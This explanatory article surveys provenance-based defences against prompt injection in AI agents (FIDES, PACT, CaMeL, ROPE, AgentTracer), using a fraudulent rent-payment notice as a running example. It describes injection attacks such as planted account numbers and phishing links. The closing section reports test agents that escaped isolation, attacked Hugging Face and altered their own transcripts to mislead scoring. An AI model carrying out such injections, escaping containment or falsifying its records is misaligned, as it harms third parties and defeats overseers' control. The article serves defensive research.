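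The PRUDENTIA system builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model each tool's policy and the context's current label, so the model can avoid calls that need approval. Before revealing hidden text, the model has to write down why it needs the text and which calls it will make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the text as trusted.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The approvals are totals for all the tasks an agent completed.

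| Agent | Approvals | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with label tracking | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Hiding text helped FIDES complete more tasks, but FIDES still needed about as many approvals as plain label tracking. Most of the reduction in approvals came from giving the planning model the rules and letting it request endorsement.

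The advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). It also cost more, at about 3.9 cents for a banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 for FIDES and 0.4 for plain label tracking, although Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce costs.

They also used WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. WASP is an easy test for PRUDENTIA because its only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text.

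Both sets of results assume that people approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking. They leave to future work the design of better approval prompts, which could show the labels and origins.

### Who may raise a label

Propagation can only make labels stricter, so a system that needs to use outside information must allow some exception. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that this tightening, called label creep, can make agents unusable without safe, automated rules for relaxing labels. For trust labels, the exception is endorsement, a deliberate and checked decision to treat an item as more trusted than its sources.

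Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential call. The user can endorse the whole email once instead of approving ten calls, but that endorsement would also cover an eleventh task if an attacker had added one. It is safer to endorse the smallest useful piece, such as one account number for one purpose.

The endorser should be someone who can check the fact and has authority over the consequences. Dana's employer pays her rent, so the finance team, not Dana, should endorse a new account number for the landlord. The team should phone the landlord on the number already on file, because a fraudulent notice could contain the fraudster's phone number. The sender can't endorse their own notice, and neither should a model that has read it, since the text could have influenced the model's output.

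Costa and colleagues mention a less demanding check, which marks a document as trusted if a prompt injection classifier finds nothing suspicious. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. Dana's notice also contains no planted command for a classifier to find.

FIDES also supports a narrower kind of endorsement. The planning model can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and the harness enforces the limit during generation. A yes-or-no answer is labeled "untrusted, yes/no". A policy may accept this label for actions where it would reject untrusted prose, because a yes-or-no answer can't contain an injected command.

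Whether a one-bit answer is safe depends on what the assistant does with it. The assistant can reasonably ask "Does the notice announce a new account?" if a "yes" makes it contact finance. It shouldn't release money because the answer to "Is the notice genuine?" is "yes", since the fraudster wrote the text that the answer is based on. The policy should also limit the number of questions, because fourteen yes/no answers have 16,384 possible combinations, more than enough to encode the last four digits of an account number. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure how well the restriction works.

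The equivalent exception for confidentiality is declassification, which lets confidential data go to more people. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to give PRUDENTIA a general way to declassify data. Whether to share private information depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each call.

Endorsement should change the trust class but not the origins. Suppose the landlord later does change banks, and finance confirms the new account, which ends in 5530. The record for that account number could then contain these fields.

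```
value: account ending 5530
origins: notice-0340 (email, sender unverified)
trust_class: internal system (was external)
purpose: payee account for Harbour Lettings
endorsed_by: finance team
check: phoned the landlord on the number on file, 2026-11-04
```

If the harness replaced the notice with "finance team" as the origin, this number would look like one that finance had obtained itself. Keeping the notice also lets the union rule pass its identifier, notice-0340, on to every payment and memory note that uses the number. If finance discovers that a fraudster had taken over the landlord's phone line, it can search for that identifier, withdraw the endorsement and find the payments it needs to recover.

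## How can provenance limit what an agent does?

Once every value has a label, the harness can use the labels to refuse a tool call, but one decision for the whole call is often too coarse. Dana asked the assistant to email her manager a summary of the notice, so the notice has to supply the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A policy that refuses any email containing outside text would block her request, while one that accepts outside text in any field would let an attacker plant an address in the notice and have the summary sent to a stranger.

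Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that whole-call decisions can't solve this. They compare two emails. In the first, the user supplies the recipient and a web page supplies the body. In the second, the web page supplies both. A monitor that checks only whether the call contains any untrusted argument can't distinguish the two, so it either blocks the legitimate email or allows the attack. Their system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), published in May 2026, checks each argument separately.

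FIDES's policies can set a separate rule for each argument, and CaMeL's can take the source of each argument into account, so the PACT paper's description of both defences as systems that decide on whole calls isn't quite fair. PACT's main contribution is a standard set of rules, so that developers don't have to invent a policy for every tool.

### Roles and contracts

PACT gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. An argument's role determines how trustworthy its value must be.

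| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Email recipient, web address, file path, payee's account | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | Trusted or user, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, API key | Trusted |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External |
| Selector | Identifier, filter | Set for each tool |
| Control | Flag that allows overwriting a file | Set for each tool |

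Each tool needs its own contract because an argument's name doesn't always show its role. For example, an argument called "query" is harmless text in a search tool but a command in a tool that edits a database.

From highest to lowest, the trust levels are trusted (constants set by the agent's own software), user (what the user typed), tool output (structured results from internal tools) and external (web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services). Each value has a tag with its origins, trust level and any unmet obligations. An obligation is something that must happen before the agent may use the value, such as a phone call from finance to the payee. When values combine, PACT applies the cautious merge rule and keeps all their obligations.

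Just before a tool runs, PACT makes three checks on every argument:

trust(value) ≥ minimum trust

origins(value) ∩ forbidden origins = ∅

obligations(value) ∪ required obligations ⊆ discharged obligations

The first check compares trust levels. The second rejects a value if any of its origins is forbidden for that argument, and the third requires that every obligation has been met. If any check fails, the whole call is blocked.

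The second check catches values that pass through several tools. If one tool summarises a web page and another uses the summary, the summary may carry the trust level of an internal tool's output, but its list of origins still includes the web page. When Fan and colleagues stopped PACT from tracking origins across steps, its security in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%.

When a value fails a check, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that allows the value to be used anyway. The certificate lists the failed check, the procedure, the roles it covers and the highest trust level it can give. The value's record still shows all its origins, as it did for the landlord's new account number after finance endorsed it.

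### PACT's check on Dana's email and payment

Suppose the assistant's software supplies the manager's address from Dana's staff profile as a trusted constant. Under PACT's default rules, the checks give the following results.

| Argument | Role | Source of the value | Trust | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email recipient | Target | Staff profile | Trusted | User | Passes |
| Email body | Content | Summary of the notice | External | External | Passes |
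| Email recipient, if the notice changes it | Target | Notice | External | User | Blocked |
| Account ending 9082 | Target | Notice | External | User | Blocked |
| Account ending 4417 | Target | Payee register | Tool output | User | Blocked |

The email works as Dana wants, and PACT rejects the fraudulent account. But it also rejects the correct account, because Dana never typed it and PACT ranks an internal tool's output below the user's own words. To allow the correct account, the company has to say explicitly that the register is a good source of account numbers.

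It can do this by giving verified account numbers a higher trust level in the register tool's contract. Or it can use a certificate issued by a procedure that looks up the account in the register. The certificate could excuse the failed trust check, cover the target role and raise the value no higher than "user". The payment tool's contract would accept certificates from this procedure, but the email tool's contract would not. Neither option would work for the account ending 9082, because it isn't in the register.

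### PACT's results

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 constructed scenarios, giving it the correct roles and provenance. It allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. A simplified version of CaMeL blocked every attack but also six of the nine legitimate actions. A simplified version of FIDES blocked three legitimate actions and missed five of the eight attacks. These versions copied only what Fan and colleagues took to be each system's decision rule, and the scenarios tested exactly the distinction that PACT draws. The test therefore shows that separate rules for arguments help, but it provides little evidence about the full CaMeL and FIDES systems.

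All three versions of PACT's contracts blocked every attack, but the coarser ones allowed much less legitimate work. PACT allowed 8.3% of that work when it required the highest trust level for every argument, 58.3% when it used one threshold for all of a tool's arguments, and 100% when it used separate roles.

The AgentDojo test is more realistic because software had to work out the roles and origins itself, and it sometimes got them wrong. The table gives percentages for five models. Fan and colleagues ran all the systems themselves.

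| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Security, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 88.9 |

On the last three models, which Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT reached 100% security and completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. For Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper reports PACT's security as 96.3% in the text but 100% in the table.

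The security figures are based on few attacks. Each figure is a multiple of 1/27, and AgentDojo has 27 attacker goals, so Fan and colleagues apparently counted each goal once per model instead of pairing it with every user task. If so, only five attacks in total succeeded against the three strongest models without any defence, and PACT stopped those five. Even if one attack in 20 could get past PACT, there would be a 25% chance that none of 27 attacks would succeed. PACT's gain over CaMeL in completed tasks is better supported because it comes from 97 tasks per model.

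The evidence for the rule itself is stronger on InjecAgent, another benchmark, where PACT and CaMeL each blocked all 1,598 attack calls. Fan and colleagues also used PACT for seven days with 15 tools. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, and PACT then blocked all 13 attacks they observed and none of the other 267 calls.

PACT does not cover two kinds of attack. The first puts harmful text inside a permitted field. If the notice contains the sentence "finance has confirmed our new account", the summary sent to Dana's manager can include it, because a message body is allowed to contain outside text. The second makes the agent call a dangerous tool with trusted values. If a notice contains a false statement that last month's rent never arrived, the assistant could pay it twice. If the company has approved the register as a source, both payments would go to the correct account and pass all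 three checks.

### CaMeL's program

CaMeL, which a group including Edoardo Debenedetti and Ilia Shumailov introduced in 2025, limits the agent before it reads any outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which Shumailov co-wrote, describes the design. A planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task. As in FIDES, a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can't call tools. For Dana, the program could look like this:

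```
notice  = find_email("landlord notice")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this notice", notice)
send_email(to=manager_of("Dana"), body=summary)
payee   = payee_register("Harbour Lettings")
pay(payee.account, payee.monthly_rent)
```

The planning model writes all five lines before the first one runs. An interpreter then runs them and attaches capabilities to each value. Capabilities are data about where the value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the notice's capabilities. At each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities against the company's policy.

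The notice can change the summary's content and influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a line to the program. If the program included "if the notice announces a new account, email finance", the fraudster could trigger that email but couldn't redirect it or insert a payment.

A fixed program doesn't protect the values it uses. If Dana asked the assistant to pay the account given in the notice, the planning model would write one line to extract the account number and another to send the payment. The program would run as planned and send the money to the fraudster, unless a policy rejected account numbers from outside email.

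FIDES's planning model chooses each step after the previous one has run, but CaMeL's has to write code to handle tool outputs before the tools return them. If the model isn't told whether the register returns "account" or "account_number", the program may crash. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add every tool's output format to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

Even with those descriptions, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. They used 112 tasks after excluding 29 that were impossible. With CaMeL in every agent, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had no security policies switched on, so the drop came from planning in advance,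 and any refusals by a policy would lower the rate further.

Other estimates vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, more than twice what Fan and colleagues measured. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with any of four models. CaMeL is poorly suited to AgentDyn's tasks, which require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Missing output formats could also have contributed to the low scores. It would be unwise to treat any one of these figures as CaMeL's general effect on task completion.

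### ROPE's rules for each task

*ROPE*, published in August 2026, lets the permitted sources depend on the task, without fixing a plan. If Dana says "pay the account ending 4417", the number should come from her message, but if she says "pay this month's rent", it has to come from somewhere else.

The method starts with a one-time setup for each set of tools. For their tests, Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 list every argument through which an attacker could cause harm and give each one a default rule. They reviewed the list and kept it fixed.

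When a user sends a request, another language model, the router, decides whether the default rules fit. It reads the request, the list and trusted facts about the user's account, such as their contacts, but none of the documents the agent will open. It records which sources the user named and can replace a default with another rule from a short menu.

| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Those in the user's request or account identity |
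| Sourced | The same, plus those from a source that the user named and the platform authenticated |
| Record | Those in the request, account identity or the user's own protected records |
| Pin | One value, or one of a short list, that the router derived from the request |
| Explicit | None, unless the router pins the target named in the request |
| Destination | Any file path outside the places that hold passwords and system files |
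| Free | Any |

The agent can then work in any order. Before a tool changes anything, ordinary code uses the exact matching described earlier to look for each guarded value in the texts that the value's rule accepts. The rules stay fixed, but the accepted texts accumulate as the agent reads.

For Dana's rent, "record" would be a sensible rule if the company treats its payee register as a protected record, since only the real account is in the register. The "sourced" rule would also reject the notice, because nobody authenticated the sender, but it would be riskier if a fraudster took over the landlord's mailbox.

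Ma and colleagues tested *ROPE* on 60 AgentDyn tasks and 560 task-attack combinations. The table compares it with DRIFT, a defence that predicts the agent's steps from the request and has a model judge departures from them. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
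| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 / 49.6 | 18.3 / 3.2 | 36.7 / 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 37.4 | 30.0 / 0.8 | 45.0 / 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7 / 50.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 21.7 / 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0 / 61.8 | 31.7 / 7.1 | 45.0 / 0.2 |

*ROPE* also remained effective when an attacker repeatedly reworded the planted text to get past it. On Qwen3-235B, rewording raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect on the rate against *ROPE*. This is expected from its design, because rewording the planted text cannot add an account number to the register.

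On three of AgentDojo's four settings, *ROPE* let through more attacks, between 3.7% and 4.6%. Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the agent did the harm in its reply to the user, for example by recommending the attacker's hotel. In another 21, it sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. For example, one planted article made the agent send a phishing link to Alice, a colleague the user had named as the recipient of a summary. In the remaining seven, the user had relied entirely on text that an attacker could edit to supply a sensitive value.

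PACT's rules would also allow the phishing link, since it arrives in a message body. PACT's perfect score on AgentDojo therefore seems partly due to luck or the models' good behaviour.

### The trade between safety and completed work

Ma and colleagues tested whether choosing rules for each task helps by replacing the router with fixed policies and rerunning GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
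|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules chosen by the router | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The router made the agent much more useful for a small loss of safety, but this result depends on having a good router. Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules over the 60 tasks, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8%. A company can prevent this by allowing the router only to tighten the defaults. With that restriction, no attacks succeeded with any router, but with the cheaper ones the agent completed only 15.0–18.3% of tasks, no more than under the strictest fixed policy.

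A strong model may resist attacks without any such system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attack success fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. But even without CaMeL, none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Although CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it has no benefit for a company using GPT-5.5, because attackers who adapted to their targets have had some success against every frontier model tested in a large study.

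The right choice probably depends on the action. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers for CaMeL. Reading public or open internal data would need only a basic check. A change within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if any value was untrusted. An irreversible or external action, such as a payment, would need full checks and stronger approval. They haven't tested the proposal, but it fits Dana's errand well, because wrongly approving her payment could cost a month's rent, whereas wrongly refusing it would only mean that somebody has to make a phone call.

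These completion rates also leave out approvals, which let the agents in Kolluri and colleagues' tests finish more tasks.

### Asking the agent to follow a document

Suppose Dana tells an assistant, "Do whatever my landlord's notice asks." She has given the notice some of her authority, so the usual distinction between her instructions and outside data no longer settles what the assistant may do.

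Qu and colleagues argue that an agent's action based on instructions in a document is authorised if the user explicitly delegated to that document and the action stays within the scope of the delegation. The principle is reasonable, but the scope is often unclear. Someone who tells an agent to "follow this recipe" hasn't agreed to let it order a new oven. Dana may have expected the notice to contain a request for a meter reading, but she probably didn't mean to let its contents determine where her employer sends money.

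CaMeL can't handle this request within a single fixed program, because the planning model would have to write the program before the steps in the notice had been read. PACT lets the agent read the notice and choose tools based on it, but Dana's delegation doesn't change PACT's rules. The payment account still needs the user's level of trust or a certificate.

*ROPE* treats delegation as permission to use a source. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to follow instructions that John had emailed about a code repository. DRIFT refused the first step because it wasn't in the plan. PFI, the defence that masks untrusted content, hid the sender's name, so its agent couldn't find the email. With *ROPE*, the agent read the email and completed the task it described, while the verifier checked the sensitive values.

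In another test, a user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions in the bill, which is the only place the payee's account number appears. *ROPE* refuses the payment because the platform hasn't authenticated the bill's author, and an attacker could have edited the file. *ROPE* refused something in 96 failed tasks where no attack was present, and 83 of those tasks failed for this reason.

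The refusal frustrates an honest user, but accepting the account would expose everyone who gets a forged bill to fraud. A company can reduce refusals by authenticating more sources, for example by having suppliers sign their bills. For payments, it should also keep a rule that delegation can't override, such as requiring the account to come from the register. Under that rule, Dana's assistant can still send the landlord a meter reading, but the notice's account number goes to finance.

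Open-ended requests of this kind are hard even without a defence. AgentDyn has only eight, and all four models failed the same three under every condition, so the tests provide little evidence about how well delegation works.

### What each system trusts

Each design assumes that certain records or decisions are correct, and Dana's employer loses money in a different way if they aren't.

| System | What it relies on | How a payment to the fraudster could get through |
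|---|---|---|
| PACT | The roles in its contracts, the labels on tool outputs, and complete tracking of origins | Someone gives the account argument the role "content" |
| CaMeL | The user's request, the tool descriptions, the interpreter and the policies | Dana pastes the notice into her request, so the planning model reads it as her words |
| ROPE | The user's request, the router, the list of sensitive arguments, authenticated senders and protected records | The router accepts the landlord's emails as a source after a fraudster has taken over the mailbox |

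CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a weakness because people often paste text they didn't write. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, but such a screen would not flag an account number. PACT and *ROPE* also treat what the user types as trusted, so they have the same weakness.

The lists of guarded arguments can have gaps too. For the banking tasks, *ROPE* guards the recipient of a payment but not the amount. If a genuine landlord sent a notice doubling the rent and the assistant took the figure from it, the assistant could pay the landlord twice the usual sum.

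All three systems also assume that tools work as described. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 skills (add-on packages for agents), in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability. If the payment tool itself is malicious, it can receive the account number ending 4417 with a perfect provenance record and still send the money elsewhere.

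## How does provenance help explain an incident?

Suppose Dana's company ran its payment check in a trial mode that recorded labels but blocked nothing. The assistant paid the rent to the account ending 9082, and two weeks later the landlord phoned to ask where the money was. An ordinary action log from the morning of the payment could contain these lines.

```
09:12  search_mail("landlord notice")      ok
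09:13  lookup_payee("Harbour Lettings")    ok
09:30  search_mail("landlord notice")      ok
09:31  lookup_payee("Harbour Lettings")    ok
09:36  send_mail(to: manager)              ok
09:37  pay(account ending 9082)            ok
```

The log shows that the assistant paid the wrong account six minutes after looking up the right one. It doesn't show which items were in the context when the model requested the payment, who wrote them or how they got there. The wrong account number could have come from something Dana typed, an edit to the register or an old memory note, and each would need a different fix. The log also has no line for the compaction at 09:25, because compaction isn't a tool call.

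### Building the provenance graph

A provenance graph connects items to the steps that read and produced them (entities and activities in PROV). Wang and colleagues point out that a flat log usually merges a tool call and its output into one record. The graph keeps them separate, so an investigator can ask separately what the tool did and where its output went.

The harness can log most of the links itself, such as which steps read an item and which step produced it. Wang and colleagues leave out a link for "happened before" because two neighbouring steps may be unrelated.

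One recommendation is to record where each link in a provenance graph came from. The harness observes some links directly, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares some itself, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest evidence, since an agent can cite a passage it didn't use. A single accuracy figure for the whole graph would hide these differences.

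The right level of detail in a provenance record depends on its purpose. A record of each run is enough for a rough audit, and a record of each step helps with debugging. Safety checks need a record of the individual arguments of each tool call. Links between single words or tokens are the most detailed and take the most resources to record. For Dana's assistant, a sensible compromise would be to record every step, plus the source of each account number and recipient.

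### Tracing backwards

The investigator starts at the wrong payment, collects every item that fed into it, then every item that fed into those, and so on, stopping at items with no recorded parent. Ordinary code can do this. The tree below shows the result, with a few minor steps left out.

```
payment-0318
  <- model call 9
       <- request-0001    (typed by Dana)
       <- register-0088   (finance team)
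       <- note-0207       (memory note, September)
            <- M-4870     (email, sender unverified)
       <- notice-0312     (mail tool, 09:30)
            <- M-5521     (email, sender unverified)
       <- summary-0305    (compaction, 09:25)
            <- request-0001
            <- register-0088
            <- notice-0298     (mail tool, 09:12)
                 <- M-5521
```

The tree's four origins are Dana's request, the register and two emails. The investigator then searches the text for 9082 and finds it in both copies of the notice and in the summary, but not in the request or the register. The number therefore entered through email M-5521. Without the graph, the investigator might have blamed Dana, because the summary carried the user tag.

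The investigator also unexpectedly learns from the tree that the memory note about the landlord sending new bank details by email came from another unverified message, M-4870, a month earlier. The fraudster may have sent that message to prepare the assistant for the false notice.

### Tracing forwards

Finding the source doesn't repair the damage. The investigator now follows the links in the other direction, from both emails to everything they reached.

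| Item reached | Content | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| summary-0305 | Tells the assistant to pay the account ending 9082 | Withdraw it and write a new one from the sources |
| mail-0316 | Tells Dana's manager about the new account | Send a correction |
| payment-0318 | The rent | Ask the bank to recall it |
| mail-0319 | A reply to a colleague about a desk booking, written later in the session | Read it once and clear it |
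| note-0207 | "The landlord sends new bank details by email." | Withdraw it |
| note-0321 | "Harbour Lettings uses the account ending 9082." | Withdraw it |
| payment-0344 | November's rent, scheduled in a later session that read note-0321 | Cancel it |

Without the forward search, the company could recover October's rent and then lose November's.

Withdrawing a note is better than deleting it because investigators still need it. Wang and colleagues use an "invalidate" link, which marks a record as unusable but keeps it in the graph. The link should record who withdrew the note and when, so that nobody later mistakes the note for a valid one.

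The search returns some items that don't need correcting and can miss copies that do. The desk-booking email appears only because the notice was still in the context when the model wrote the email. Keeping only the results that contain "9082" would remove such items, but it would also remove note-0207, which contains no number and still needs withdrawing. If Dana's manager copied the account number into a private spreadsheet, the harness has no record of that copy, so the correction should include a request for recipients to check their own copies.

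### Presence and influence

The graph proves that the notice was in the context, and the unusual number makes its source easy to establish. The graph doesn't explain why the assistant ignored the register, which was also in the context and had the right account. Perhaps the memory note made the change look routine. To test that, the investigator has to estimate what the assistant would have done without the note.

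One method is to replay the model call with an item removed and compare how often the assistant makes the same payment:

effect of an item = P(payment with the full context) − P(payment without the item)

The replay has to feed the model the recorded tool results, because running the tools again would send more money to the fraudster. It also needs many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The invented results below are for 20 runs of each version.

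| Context replayed | Payments to the account ending 9082 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 18 of 20 |
| Without the notice | 17 of 20 |
| Without the notice and the summary | 0 of 20 |
| Without the memory note | 6 of 20 |

If the investigator removes only the notice, the notice looks harmless because the summary still contains the number. The investigator has to remove every item derived from the email, and needs the provenance graph to find them all. With those items removed, the email has an effect of 0.9, and the memory note has an effect of 0.6. The two effects add up to more than 1 because the payment usually depended on both the email and the note, so they can't be read as shares of the blame.

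Removing an item can also change the task. Without the notice, the assistant has nothing to summarise and might stop before it pays anybody. Replacing 9082 with another number throughout the context is a cleaner test of where the number came from. If the payments use the new number, the assistant copied it from one of the items where it was replaced.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmless items also influence what an agent does. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository, but the download page contains planted instructions that lead to a malicious tool call. Removing a legitimate intermediate result could also prevent that call, so a test that removes items to see whether the call still happens might list that result as a suspect. Some other methods score how much each passage contributed to the call. They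 may identify the right page, but they don't connect the separate steps of the attack.

Asking the assistant why it paid takes less work than a replay, but the answer proves little. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites research in which models' stated reasons left out factors that had changed their answers. The paper's system treats an agent's explanation as a list of claims and checks them against facts held on a server. It can block an action if a claim is false, but it doesn't authorise an action because the explanation is persuasive. The system is also designed for cases where causal attribution methods fail. One such method, *AttriGuard* (2026), tries to establish what caused a tool call.

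### How AgentTracer finds the source

AgentTracer, Yao and colleagues' system, avoids replay by comparing each tool call with what the user authorised. It starts from a suspicious call, such as the deletion of a file, and goes back to the last user request before it. A language model reads the reasoning that the agent recorded before each call and links the call to the item that prompted it. AgentTracer then checks the action, its target and any conditions against the request. It traces the unauthorised calls backwards, and if the path ends at outside content, it reports that content as the source.

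Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, hidden among 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. It found the exact log line where the planted text entered in 94.17% of cases. Of the steps it reported, 93.56% belonged to the attack. It recovered 90.25% of the attack's steps, but the ones it missed could matter a great deal. In the software example, the planted text made the agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its own memory. An investigator who missed the key would leave the attacker with access to the account.

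They also compared several methods on 100 attacks. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Attack detected | Entry point found | Reported steps that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98 | 94 | 93.2 |
| AgentArmor | 99 | 76 | 53.6 |
| Codex, reading the log directly | 93 | 70 | 51.0 |
| NeuroTaint | 98 | 40 | 91.4 |

All four usually detected the attack, but three often failed to find where it entered. NeuroTaint's 40% is surprising given the strong results in its own paper. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some rival systems from published descriptions, which could partly explain the gap.

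Every log in the tracing tests contained a successful attack, so the 94% doesn't measure how often AgentTracer would wrongly identify a document as the cause when the agent had made a mistake. In a separate test on clean logs, 13 of 369 legitimate steps were wrongly marked as unauthorised. The error rate for documents should be lower than that, because AgentTracer requires a whole path of steps marked unauthorised leading back to outside content.

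AgentTracer also depends on the agent's recorded reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choices. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls by time order instead, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer could miss a fraud like Dana's, because it lets a file supply the payee and the amount if a user says "pay the bill in bill.txt". If Dana had asked the assistant to pay as the notice directed, AgentTracer would probably have treated the payment to 9082 as authorised.

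### Logs that the agent can't change

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the logs, which a company has to ensure. If Dana's assistant could write to its own log, an attacker could plant text instructing it to delete the line for the notice or add one recording that Dana supplied the account number.

The harness should therefore send each record to a separate logging service that, like the provenance store, is out of reach of the agent's tools. The service only appends records to the log. It links them in a hash chain and regularly sends the latest hash to a system under different control, such as the auditor's. If the service sends a hash every ten minutes and an intruder takes it over at 10:07, the intruder can rewrite the records since 10:00 without detection, but not the older ones.

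Few agent systems seem to protect their provenance records against tampering. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper evidence, signatures or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Unprotected records may be acceptable when a developer debugs their own agent, but they are a poor basis for an audit, because the company that holds them may also be at fault.

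A tamper-evident log can still contain false records. If the agent can give the harness a false account of which command ran, the log will preserve that account. The harness should therefore compare its records with those of another system, such as a bank's list of payments.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is an unusually detailed account of tracing an incident of this scale.

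Hugging Face's investigators had already reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the company's own logs. But those logs covered what happened on Hugging Face's side, not what the agents had read beforehand. The METR reviewers had two further sets of records:

- a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their recorded reasoning.

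The board was a storage area in a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. It held about 20 million entries, and about 1.2 million of them began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for their messages. The reviewers worked with the "zz" entries, and an OpenAI researcher helped them confirm that the rest didn't look like deliberate messages.

Working out who wrote each message was harder. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents wrote their messages as the names of folders in the service. They also invented names for themselves, so a name in a message didn't show which run had written it. Nineteen of them published keys and began signing messages on 13 July, but they signed only about 430 that day. Signatures can show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which run held the key.

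The reviewers took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each one. They found the exact call for 93 messages and the probable agent for another six.

This backward search also showed the reviewers that transcripts were missing. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers checked 15 messages about the attack and found the writer of only three in that set. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Any investigator can use the share of actions that can't be traced to a source to estimate how much of the record is missing.

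The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers found moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a date command, and estimated the times of the steps in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A timestamp on every tool call would have made these estimates unnecessary.

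### What remained uncertain

Some agents had tampered with their own records. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Agents could also have edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights that might have let them do so. METR considers this unlikely.

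Parts of the record were also missing. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost activity when the agents' containers restarted. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

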